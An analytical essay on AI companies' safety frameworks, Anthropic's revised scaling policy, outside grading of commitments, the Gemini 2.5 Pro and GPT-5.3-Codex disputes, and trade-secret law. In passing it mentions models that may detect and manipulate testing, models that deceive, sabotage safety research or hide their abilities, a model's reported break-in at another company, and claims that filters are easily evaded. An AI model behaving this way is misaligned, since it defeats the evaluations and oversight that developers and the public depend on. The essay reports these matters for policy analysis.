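RAND, a research institute, grades the security of model weights. SL4 is meant to stop theft by state-level adversaries.

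The plan mostly lists activities that a company can complete, while the recommendations describe results that it would have to demonstrate. Anthropic could carry out its whole plan for automated research and still be unable to show that the model was safe. It does expect to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level, which it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

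Anthropic still promises to delay developing or releasing a model above the threshold for automated AI research in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

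If instead one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies, although this is the race people worry about most. Anthropic also admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, but it didn't say that it would.

If Anthropic proceeds despite high industry-wide risk, partly because its own models would add little to that risk, the Risk Report must compare the company with its competitors. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

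#### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many critics thought it had. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments there on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another commenter said that people had relied on the pledge when they chose their careers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reproduces an exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

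Several of these critics don't want the old policy back. Habryka calls it obviously unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for the broken promise. Mowshowitz is glad Anthropic announced the change openly and in advance. He concludes that readers should now treat all of Anthropic's promises as statements of intent.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. He replies that:

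- the policy always allowed revisions, and this one took about a year of hard work;
- when he helped to develop the idea of such policies, a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He hoped that they would push companies to improve their safeguards and give regulators something to build on;
- if Anthropic paused alone, it would probably look alarmist, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity;
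- the critics have offered few specifics about who promised what, and who relied on it.

Hubinger said in his defence that he had only stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His colleague Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026.

The old text did include a right to revise, but that doesn't settle the complaint. The old exception applied when another developer had gone ahead without safeguards or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach a threshold first. That is a substantial change, and a reader in 2024 could reasonably not have expected it. Whether the new policy is safer depends on how competitors and governments would react to a pause, which neither side can show.

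GovAI's reviewers were at first rather negative about the change, then became more positive. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer candour to a promise it wouldn't keep.

Competition is a weaker reason for refusing promises that would barely slow a company down. GovAI suggests, for instance, that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, or to board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors. Some critics also see a financial motive. One commenter on LessWrong complained that hardly anyone had mentioned how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain if the company went public. A possible financial motive is a reason to examine the argument from competition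 carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Information that would help attackers

Public safety is one reason Anthropic redacts its Risk Reports. The same concern applies to a plan in the table above, to identify the most worrying ways someone could use a model to develop a new weapon and share them with policymakers. Few people would want Anthropic to publish those findings, and it doesn't promise to.

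Publishing a test can make its results less reliable. The questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being more capable. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and publishing a test would presumably make it easier for them to recognise.

The risk of helping attackers explains the gap between public and internal documents better than scientific uncertainty does, because staff need some of the same information that attackers want. But this risk applies to only part of a framework, since an attacker gains very little from learning who approves a release or which score leads to stronger safeguards.

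Attackers can also learn about some defences by trying them. Habryka estimates that about ten hours of effort is enough to get past the safeguards of basically any model, although he says he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question. If he is roughly right, secrecy about the filters may hide more from the public than from a determined attacker. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the evidence of what publication would reveal is often in the material the company withholds.

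### Agreeing on the words

Karnofsky describes how many people a single safety goal can involve. Anthropic wanted to make it hard to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into its products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, or decided which customers should be exempt. Partners who offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. These people had different managers, priorities and views on what was dangerous. For each goal in the new Roadmap, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought it was feasible.

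A company can postpone this work by using general wording, but it eventually has to decide what the wording requires. For example, Anthropic's staff disagreed about the ASL-3 security standard. Some thought it had to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights, and others thought it required less. In May 2025, Anthropic revised the policy so that the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. That may be correct, but Anthropic chose the less demanding standard in the same month that it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

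The difficulty of agreeing on wording explains why a company might have no exact rule. It is a weaker explanation for keeping a rule internal, because the staff who follow it must already have agreed on the words. Publishing the rule could still cause disagreement, since some staff might accept a sentence as a working procedure but object to it as a public promise. Publication can also help. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky noticed that people considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

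### An invented example: 60 percent or "meaningful help"

Suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, are about to release equally capable models. Both companies and all the figures are invented.

Alder's public framework promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60 percent on a named test of 200 questions about laboratory problems. Birch's promises the same safeguards if a model gives "meaningful help" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Birch's staff use the same test internally, but they also interview experts and run trials with volunteers. Each company's model answers 126 of the 200 questions correctly, or 63 percent.

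**The test is faulty.** Staff at both companies find that the training data included 20 of the test questions with their answers, and that the models got all 20 right. Without those questions, the score is 106 out of 180, or 58.9 percent.

Alder can now either add safeguards it may not need, which will frustrate legitimate biologists, or change its framework after seeing the result. Even an honest correction will look like an attempt to avoid the safeguards. Also, 60 percent may not mean the same thing on the shorter test, since the remaining questions may be harder. Birch's staff reach a sensible decision more easily. They give the test less weight, find nothing alarming in the other evidence and release the model without the extra safeguards.

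Now suppose the test is sound, and a model with this score really could help someone make a weapon. Alder has to add the safeguards. If it doesn't, anyone who learns the score can show that it broke its promise.

Birch may well add them too. But a manager anxious about the launch date can argue that the test exaggerates, that the experts disagree, and that the help isn't "meaningful". Birch then announces that its staff found no meaningful help. It would have published the same sentence if the test really had been faulty, so an outsider can't tell whether the decision was good.

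Birch's wording can also be stricter than Alder's. If the model had scored just 55 percent, but volunteers in the trial had done much better with it than without it, only Birch's promise would have required safeguards. Broad wording can cover dangers that a test misses, if staff apply it honestly.

Even on a sound test, a score of 63 percent is only an estimate of the model's true rate. If the 200 questions are a random sample of those Alder could have asked, the standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 56 to 70 percent, so the result doesn't establish that the true rate is above 60 percent. Alder's rule avoids this question by making the score itself the trigger. People at Birch have to debate what the score shows, and the public won't see that debate.

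### Whether legal duties make frameworks thinner

If a law obliges a company to comply with the framework it publishes, the company can lower its legal risk by publishing a vaguer one. California's SB 53 has imposed this duty since January 1, 2026. If this were the main reason frameworks are vague, those published before that date should be more detailed than later ones.

The earlier documents don't fit this explanation very well. Google's first framework, in May 2024, set out how often it aimed to test its models but didn't tie particular safeguards to the results. Anthropic removed several numerical rules in October 2024. OpenAI's version of April 2025 generally didn't specify how sure the company had to be that a safeguard worked. Karnofsky began to push for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, almost a year before California's duty took effect. Companies had other reasons to be vague,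 though they may also have seen such laws coming.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the legal duty began, and the timing suggests a possible link. But companies' compliance frameworks aren't always less detailed than their voluntary policies. OpenAI's gives less detail on approvals and internal use, but is quite precise about severe harm and its top cyber tier. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks, radiological threats and nuclear threats, all of which, as GovAI points out, the company removed from its voluntary policy in February.

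Legislation may have a clearer effect on where companies put the detail, since OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary policy as well as a compliance framework. Anthropic says its new approach to public goals gives readers "much more detail than is required under existing legislation", and describes those goals as nonbinding. A cautious lawyer might well recommend this arrangement, with modest wording in the legally required document and ambitious wording elsewhere.

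Anthropic's own explanation, which fits the same facts, is that it wants its voluntary policy to concentrate on the most severe risks and not to grow with every new legal obligation. The published texts can't show which explanation is correct. Earlier drafts might, if they showed who had removed a figure and why. On the public evidence, legal duties may encourage companies to publish frameworks with little detail, but such frameworks also existed without those duties. The incentive to leave out detail should also be weaker where a law specifies what a framework must contain than where it only enforces whatever the company chooses to write.

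### Marking firm commitments and expectations

Companies could avoid part of this problem by publishing both firm commitments and non-binding expectations, with clear labels. Birch, for instance, could write:

- **Commitment:** We will add the safeguards before release if a model gives meaningful help.
- **Expectation:** At present, we expect to treat a score of 60 percent on this test as meaningful help.
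- **Commitment:** If we depart from that expectation, we will publish the score and our reasons before release.

Birch could still discount a faulty test, but it would have to tell the public about the 20 leaked questions, and outsiders could check whether the explanation made sense. If the test was sound, Birch would have to defend its decision without such an explanation. The last commitment matters most here, because without it Birch could ignore the expectation and nobody would know.

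Anthropic's current policy partly separates firm commitments from other statements, with non-binding Roadmap goals and a separate column for recommendations. But the column for the company's own plans mixes commitments ("we will maintain") with expectations ("we expect to continuously meet"). A careful reader can tell the two apart, but a separate list of firm commitments would be easier to use.

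Habryka argues that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, but the company may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. A notice period for weaker commitments would help, as would a rule against applying them to models the company has already tested. Karnofsky wants revisions to meet some resistance, though a little less than this one did.

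A company could also find it convenient to classify all its expensive measures as expectations. Karnofsky thinks public goals still work, because missing one embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders and shows up in performance reviews. He cites Anthropic's filters against weapons requests as evidence that public goals can get results, but the company set that goal under the old policy, when missing it could in principle have stopped a release. He concedes he can't be confident the Roadmap will work as well.

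He also admits that nothing in the new policy forces a Roadmap or Risk Report to be good. He is relying on outsiders to compare different companies' documents, and on the weaker companies to feel some pressure. There wasn't much to compare in March 2026, when GovAI wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

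## How outsiders check companies against their published commitments

Outsiders can hold a company to its safety commitments if four things happen:

1. The company publishes a commitment.
2. Evidence of what it did becomes available.
3. Someone compares the evidence with the commitment.
4. A mismatch costs the company something.

xAI's release of its Grok 4 model in July 2025 shows most of this sequence. The company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out, it then released the model without a model card, which is much the same thing as a system card. Anyone could see that the document was missing, so the comparison was easy. It is less clear that the omission cost xAI anything beyond criticism.

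Stelling and colleagues expect public assessments to have the most effect when a company's reputation affects its hiring or its relations with regulators. Investors and business customers may also take an interest in the assessments, and some laws now impose fines as well.

### Where the sequence fails

Vague wording makes every step of checking a commitment harder, as with the invented company Birch's promise about "meaningful help". Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined set thresholds in similar terms, such as "meaningful uplift". With such wording, outsiders don't know which test results to look for, careful readers can disagree about the same facts, and the company can tell critics that they misread the text.

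A precise commitment is also hard to check if the evidence stays inside the company. If a company promises to test its models every three months but doesn't publish the dates, outsiders have to rely on its word, a leak, or an accident that exposes a missed test. Critics who only suspect a breach usually just ask questions, which puts little pressure on the company.

A company may also change its commitments before anyone compares them with its conduct. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, published that August, no longer contained them. This arguably wasn't a breach, because a draft isn't a firm promise. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several places. In the draft, it committed to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, but in the final version it wrote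 only that it "may notify" them.

Google made similar changes to its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025. Version 3.0 replaced the three internal councils named in version 2.0 with an "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of the threshold for automated AI research, while version 3.0 mentions only "historical rates". Someone who kept the old version can compare it with Google's conduct, but Google can answer that it follows the new one.

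Some of these changes may be improvements, or may affect only what the company publishes. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily tell without a changelog that gives reasons. Anthropic did explain why it dropped its pause pledge, so critics could respond to its reasons.

### Grading the published text

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks to find out how much they promise. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion is whether the company has clearly stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

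A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice, 10 percent for a bare mention, and 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent for increasingly complete text. "We will" earns more than "we may consider". Two researchers split the criteria between them for the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

The criteria fall into four groups:

| Group | What the graders looked for | Lowest and highest score | Median | Best available text |
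|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks, and to work out how they could cause harm | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, and measurable thresholds | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specified safeguards, with evidence that they work | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Clear responsibility, internal challenge, audits and openness | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |

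The criteria within a group are weighted by how important the graders thought they were, but the four groups count equally. Anthropic's overall score is therefore (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or about 34 percent, the highest of the twelve companies. OpenAI got 33 percent, Google DeepMind 20 and Cohere 8, the lowest. The median was 18 percent.

The last column of the table gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the frameworks. This company would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. Since a competitor has already published each of those passages, it's hard to argue that publishing them is impossible. But it may be easier for some companies than for others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in model capabilities, and a company with less capable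 models may face less pressure to carry out what it writes.

The median score among the twelve companies for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent. Anthropic got 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Cohere, G42 (a company from the United Arab Emirates) and Microsoft each got 25 percent for roles that partly resemble one, and the other eight got 0. The scores are based only on the text of the frameworks, so some of the eight may have such an officer but not mention it there.

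The gap between the best available text and the median is also widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banks, but that nobody may yet know how to quantify some AI risks. If so, a low score for governance is harder to excuse than a low score for risk analysis.

The most important result for accountability may be that no company scored above 10 percent on measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse. Such a target could be a maximum rate at which attackers get past the filters. Without one, an outsider who learned the real rate would have nothing to compare it with.

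These percentages measure the frameworks against a deliberately ambitious standard and are not estimates of safety. The researchers expected low scores from a young industry. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent. They published their reasons for every score, so a sceptical reader can check G42's.

### What a grade for text can't detect

A company that tests carefully but publishes little will get a lower grade than one that promises a lot and does none of it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and their results contain likely examples.

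Google DeepMind scored only 12 percent for governance, partly because it had removed the names of its councils, though the councils may still meet and do the same work. xAI tied for the highest score, 75 percent, for publicly disclosing its risk assessments, although it had released Grok 4 without a model card. The graders gave xAI credit for what it wrote in its framework and didn't count the missing model card against it.

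Some outside reviewers graded companies on whether a commitment exists, without judging whether it is any good. A company can therefore score well by defining a threshold, even if the threshold is so high that no model would reach it before causing harm.

The researchers defend giving companies lower grades for practices they haven't published. They argue that the criteria cover things companies should document publicly, and that if detailed promises expose a company to liability, this is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. This is a good defence of the grades as a measure of accountability, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which company is more careful.

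The grades also go out of date. Anthropic's 34 percent is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Asking companies about unpublished practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence on nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The evidence covers 37 indicators and runs up to June 3, 2026. The institute also sent each company a survey. Of the survey's 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing policies, 9 about safety practices, frameworks and teams, 6 about outside testing before release, and only 3 about how the company uses its models internally.

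Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged the experts' grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The survey lets a company get credit for something it hasn't published. Z.ai has no published framework, so Stelling and colleagues couldn't grade it. But it answered the survey, and the institute praised its "meaningful incident-response infrastructure". Z.ai got a D- for safety frameworks, while DeepSeek, which has no framework either and didn't answer the survey, got an F. However, Alibaba Cloud also got a D- without a framework or a survey response, so Z.ai's answers may not explain the difference.

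Companies can decline to answer the survey for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were the only ones of seven companies to answer, according to the institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). A year later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, out of nine companies. Taking part is one of the index's 37 indicators, so a company that declines slightly lowers its score.

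The answers are the companies' own accounts, and the institute has no access to the records behind them. But it publishes the answers, so employees have a chance to notice a false one, and later reviewers can treat an answer as another stated commitment.

The index measures more than whether companies keep their promises. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which reflects its opinions. One of the seven experts on the panel, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of not following its framework. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether her role at Encode affected the grading.

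The reviewers found that the public reassurances of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behavior and statements about legislation. The institute concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly from the index that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting alternative.

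### Checking the White House commitments

A third method is to take one set of promises and look for evidence that companies kept them. Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as adversarial testing, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

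A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13 percent).

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept its promise. It does not show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. This distinction matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may protect their weights well and prefer not to describe how. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators through public documents, so the others could probably disclose a little more without helping thieves.

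(Wang and colleagues give two averages for weight security, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. The lower figure fits their other results better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two of the three points each, which was the highest score. If Google and Amazon, the only others with any points, got one each, the total is 8 out of 48, or about 17 percent.)

Some high scores also mean little. The companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, largely because those with no audio or image models passed automatically.

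The study also gives a rough measure of how much vague wording matters. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76 percent). They had designed the indicators to be as clear as possible, but they still disagreed, often because the original commitments were ambiguous. For instance, companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide what that meant before they could score it. All the authors discussed each disagreement until they reached a final score.

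The three assessments produce very different numbers for the same companies:

| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | Broader practice (Future of Life Institute) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 83% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 77% |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 67% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 73% |
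| xAI | 16% | F | Not a signatory |

OpenAI's scores of 33 percent and 83 percent are consistent because the first compares its framework with an ambitious standard from other industries, while the second counts fairly modest promises for which it had published some evidence. The order of the companies is more informative than their scores. Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest on all three measures, but Google is slightly behind Meta when only the framework counts and clearly ahead on the other two. Stelling and colleagues attribute this partly to Google's discretionary wording.

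### The Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on March 25, 2025. It didn't publish a model card until April 16, about three weeks later.

Critics of Google relied on two of its promises. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would report publicly on its significant new models, including their capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024 it promised to be open with the public about how it assesses and reduces risks. Google's own framework would have been less useful to the critics, because Stelling and colleagues graded a later version and found no commitment to share evaluation results with the public.

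Google answered that the March release was experimental. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

Whether Google broke a promise depends mostly on when the report was due. The White House indicators list what a report should contain, but neither they nor the transparency clause of the Seoul commitments set a deadline. Read literally, Google kept its promise, because it published a report before general availability in June. But people outside the company could use the model from the first day. Calling it experimental didn't make it any harder to misuse, and readers who wanted to know about its dangers needed the report then. The commitment does little to restrict a company that can postpone its report by choosing a label.

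When Google published the model card, some experts complained that it contained too little detail. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google maintained that it had honoured them. The commitments were voluntary, so no authority had to decide who was right, and the consequence for Google was bad publicity.

Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence three months before the release. Google's 77 percent in their study therefore includes none of this.

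### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February 2026, was about a more specific promise. It also arose after California had legally required companies to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card describes the model as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but applied the associated safeguards anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that these included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the advanced capabilities. The safeguards were mainly meant to prevent misuse.

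The complaint was about a different danger, that the model itself might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its true abilities. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework also calls for special safeguards against this kind of misbehaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

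OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed to apply the extra safeguards. It said the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the system card. By its account, the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

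This defence works only if the wording requires a model to be autonomous, as well as have high cyber capability, before the safeguards apply. OpenAI would then still have to show that this model wasn't autonomous.

#### The wording

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. AI Lab Watch had been less sure ten months earlier, before the dispute over this model. In April 2025 it summarised the rule as requiring safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, but added the word "probably".

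That summary supports OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear, but it contains no condition about autonomy, so it is closer to the Midas Project's reading. It also suggests that the duty may depend on how widely OpenAI's staff use a model, which is even harder for outsiders to observe than a public release.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. This seems right whichever reading is correct, because a company that explains its rule in the same document that announces a release already knows which reading would allow the release. OpenAI was still linking to the April 2025 framework in September 2026, so the sentence it called ambiguous had apparently gone unchanged for another seven months.

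#### The model's autonomy

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, listed long-range autonomy among the areas for which the company was still developing threat models and evaluations. In February 2026 the company still had no definitive test for this. It relied on tests of something related, known as proxies, and said that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

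The Midas Project objected that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-5.3-Codex could take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A long coding task under a user's supervision isn't necessarily long-range autonomy, so this description doesn't prove the critics right. Outsiders would need the proxy results and the experts' reasoning to judge whether the model has long-range autonomy.

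OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties differently. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't establish that the model was High in that category, but omitted the safeguards that depended on long-range autonomy even though it couldn't definitively rule that capability out. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence about autonomy than about cyber capability, but taking the same precaution in both cases would have been more consistent.

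#### The outcome

The California attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The reported allegations in the state's lawsuit that November concern other events, so they don't show how a court would read the disputed sentence. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as the company follows the plan and is honest about it.

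The same critics returned to the framework in July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved, which OpenAI had deployed only internally, appeared to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Johnston agreed, based on a "plain reading" of the text. If they were right, OpenAI should have had much stronger safeguards before continuing development.

The wording was less of an obstacle this time, because OpenAI had published a fairly specific definition of Critical. The critics had more trouble with the evidence, since they knew about the model's abilities mainly from its break-in at another company and didn't know what OpenAI's own tests had found beforehand. Calvin could only ask whether OpenAI disputed the Critical designation and whether it would have the required safeguards before going further.

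## Which safety information is a trade secret

Internal test results don't become trade secrets just because a company calls them proprietary when critics ask for them. Much of what frameworks leave out doesn't clearly meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

### The legal tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, so a federal definition and a state one both matter to them. The federal definition is in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), and Congress gave it its present form in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It covers business, scientific and technical information of all kinds, on two conditions:

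- the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret;
- the information has independent economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

A company can't make a published number a trade secret by marking it confidential, and a valuable method isn't protected as one unless the company makes a real effort to keep it secret.

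California's definition, in Civil Code *Section 3426.1* (2023), is nearly the same, but it doesn't mention whether others could readily discover the information. A fact that rivals could work out but haven't may therefore qualify more easily under state law.

Under *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), information is secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it. The "precise configuration and assembly" of components can also be secret, so a training recipe could qualify even if every technique in it has been published. To be a trade secret, the information must also have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Directive, count information as commercially valuable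 if its disclosure would harm the holder's technical potential, finances, strategic position or ability to compete. They exclude trivial information and the ordinary skills that employees gain at work.

None of these laws stops a rival from discovering the same information independently or by taking apart a product it obtained lawfully. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that the Directive gives the holder remedies against people who acquire, use or disclose the information unlawfully, but no exclusive right to it.

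A trade secret therefore gives a company a legal claim against people who steal or leak it, but doesn't by itself entitle the company to refuse a regulator or ignore a disclosure law. The Directive explicitly leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities.

### Publishing a secret and sharing it in confidence

If Anthropic published a training method on its website, every competitor could read it. The method would be generally known and lose its value as a secret, and taking the page down a week later probably wouldn't restore that value.

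Sharing the method with a reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential is different. Under both American statutes, someone who learned a secret in circumstances that created a duty to protect it commits misappropriation by disclosing it without consent. The company can sue if the reviewer leaks, and the agreement is itself evidence of reasonable measures. The duty matters more than the number of readers. Anthropic can show an unredacted Risk Report to 200 employees and still have a secret, as long as they all have to keep it. (A lawsuit after a leak may compensate the company, but it can't make competitors forget what they read.)

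Sharing a document confidentially may not protect it if the recipient has no duty of confidence, or if another law lets the recipient publish it. Under Section 3426.7 of the California Civil Code, the state's trade-secret act doesn't affect what public agencies release under the California Public Records Act. A company therefore can't rely on the trade-secret act to stop a Californian agency from releasing a document the company sent it. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive likewise leaves authorities' existing confidentiality duties unchanged.

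Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows the company to remove material from an external reviewer's copy if sharing it would endanger the company's "legal right to treat it as confidential". Anthropic expects this to be uncommon, and says it wouldn't redact a reviewer's copy merely because the material was sensitive or might leak.

### Applying the tests to a safety framework

The table applies these tests to the main contents of a framework and the internal material behind it. The definitions don't mention AI safety information, and a real case would depend on facts about the company. **Nearly all the entries are therefore reasoned judgements, not legal findings.** The exception is model size and cost, which Anthropic itself classes as proprietary.

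| Information | Does secrecy have commercial value? | Could disclosure help attackers? | Does an outsider need it to judge risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Little | Little | Yes, or there is nothing to compare the model with |
| Test questions | Some, if they were expensive to write | Yes, if they contain dangerous knowledge | A sample and a description may be enough |
| Test scores | Some, since they reveal a model's strengths and weaknesses | A little, since they show which model to misuse | Yes |
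| Training methods | A lot | Usually little | Only if the method affects a danger or the reliability of a test |
| Model size and cost | A lot | Little | Rarely |
| Filter design | Some | Yes | Usually not, but the filter's failure rate is important |
| Security of model weights | Little | Yes | The level of protection, but not the details |
| Staffing and decision procedures | Little | Little, unless names make staff into targets | Yes, especially who can stop a release |

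The case for secrecy is weakest for thresholds and decision procedures. A rival would gain almost nothing from knowing who must approve a Google release or what score triggers an alert, and an attacker wouldn't gain much more. Neither looks much like a trade secret, though Google may have other reasons for leaving them out of its framework, such as wanting freedom to change them.

Several other items combine information that outsiders need with information that rivals or attackers want. For example, a company could publish the share of attacks that get through its filters but withhold the filters' design, which would help attackers evade them. Trade secrecy is also a poor excuse for the lack of measurable safeguard targets that Stelling and colleagues found, because a company can publish a target without revealing how to reach it.

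### Trade secrets, security and embarrassment

A company may withhold a fact because a rival could use it, because an attacker could use it, or because it makes the company look bad. Only the first reason is directly about trade secrets. For example, the way a company protects its model weights may have little value to a competitor, but publishing it could still be reckless because an attacker could use it. Calling it a trade secret obscures that reason.

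Embarrassing information is harder to separate from trade secrets. Suppose a company's staff estimate that determined users get past its weapons filter in 30 percent of attempts. If the figure came out, the company could lose customers because they had learned something true about the product, not because a competitor had used the figure to build a better one.

A lawyer could still argue that the estimate fits the definitions. The federal definition covers information whose "disclosure or use" could profit someone else, and a rival might profit by publicizing the 30 percent estimate. The European recital about harm to business interests is also fairly broad. But trade-secret law exists mainly to protect investment in useful knowledge, and it would be odd if the law gave a product's faults more protection the worse they were.

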